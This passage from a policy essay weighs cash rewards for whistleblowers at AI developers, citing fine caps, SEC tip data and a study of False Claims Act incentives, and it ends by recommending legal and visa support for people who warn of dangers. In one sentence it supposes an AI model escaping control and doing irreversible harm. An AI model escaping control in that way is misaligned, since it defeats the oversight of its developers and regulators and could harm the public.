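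Even where a law does apply, the fines may be too small. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company that broke the Act's ordinary rules for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. A whistleblower's share of 10% to 30% would then be $3 million to $9 million, which might persuade someone with $2 million in shares to take the risk.

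The usual objection to rewards is that they attract false or opportunistic reports, and they certainly attract weak ones. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. An AI regulator with 20 specialists could not read tips at that rate.

The SEC pays whistleblowers only after a successful case, so a tipster who invents a story earns nothing. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied the effects of court rulings that made rewards under the False Claims Act more or less attractive. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) reports that stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and that the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra cases had been mostly meritless, that share should have fallen.

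Whistleblowers who are paid a percentage of the fine have a reason to wait while the violation gets worse, which is a greater worry with AI than with fraud. A fraud that runs for another six months costs investors more money, which the company can sometimes repay, but a model that escapes in the meantime could do irreversible harm. A regulator could discourage waiting by cutting the reward for each month of delay. It could also follow the SEC in letting people report inside the company first without losing priority. The SEC treats an employee who comes to it within 120 days of an internal report as if they had come on the day of that report.

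Rewards could also tempt staff to copy more secret material than a report needs. A secure government channel would limit the damage, and the regulator could refuse to pay anyone who took model weights or gave the material to someone else.

On balance, a reward makes sense for reports that a developer has broken a binding safety rule, as long as the fines are large enough to fund it. Rewards are less suited to warnings about dangers that break no law, because a regulator would have to put a monetary value on a disaster that never happened. A lawyer, a salary during the dispute and a visa that doesn't expire with the job would be more useful to people who give those warnings.
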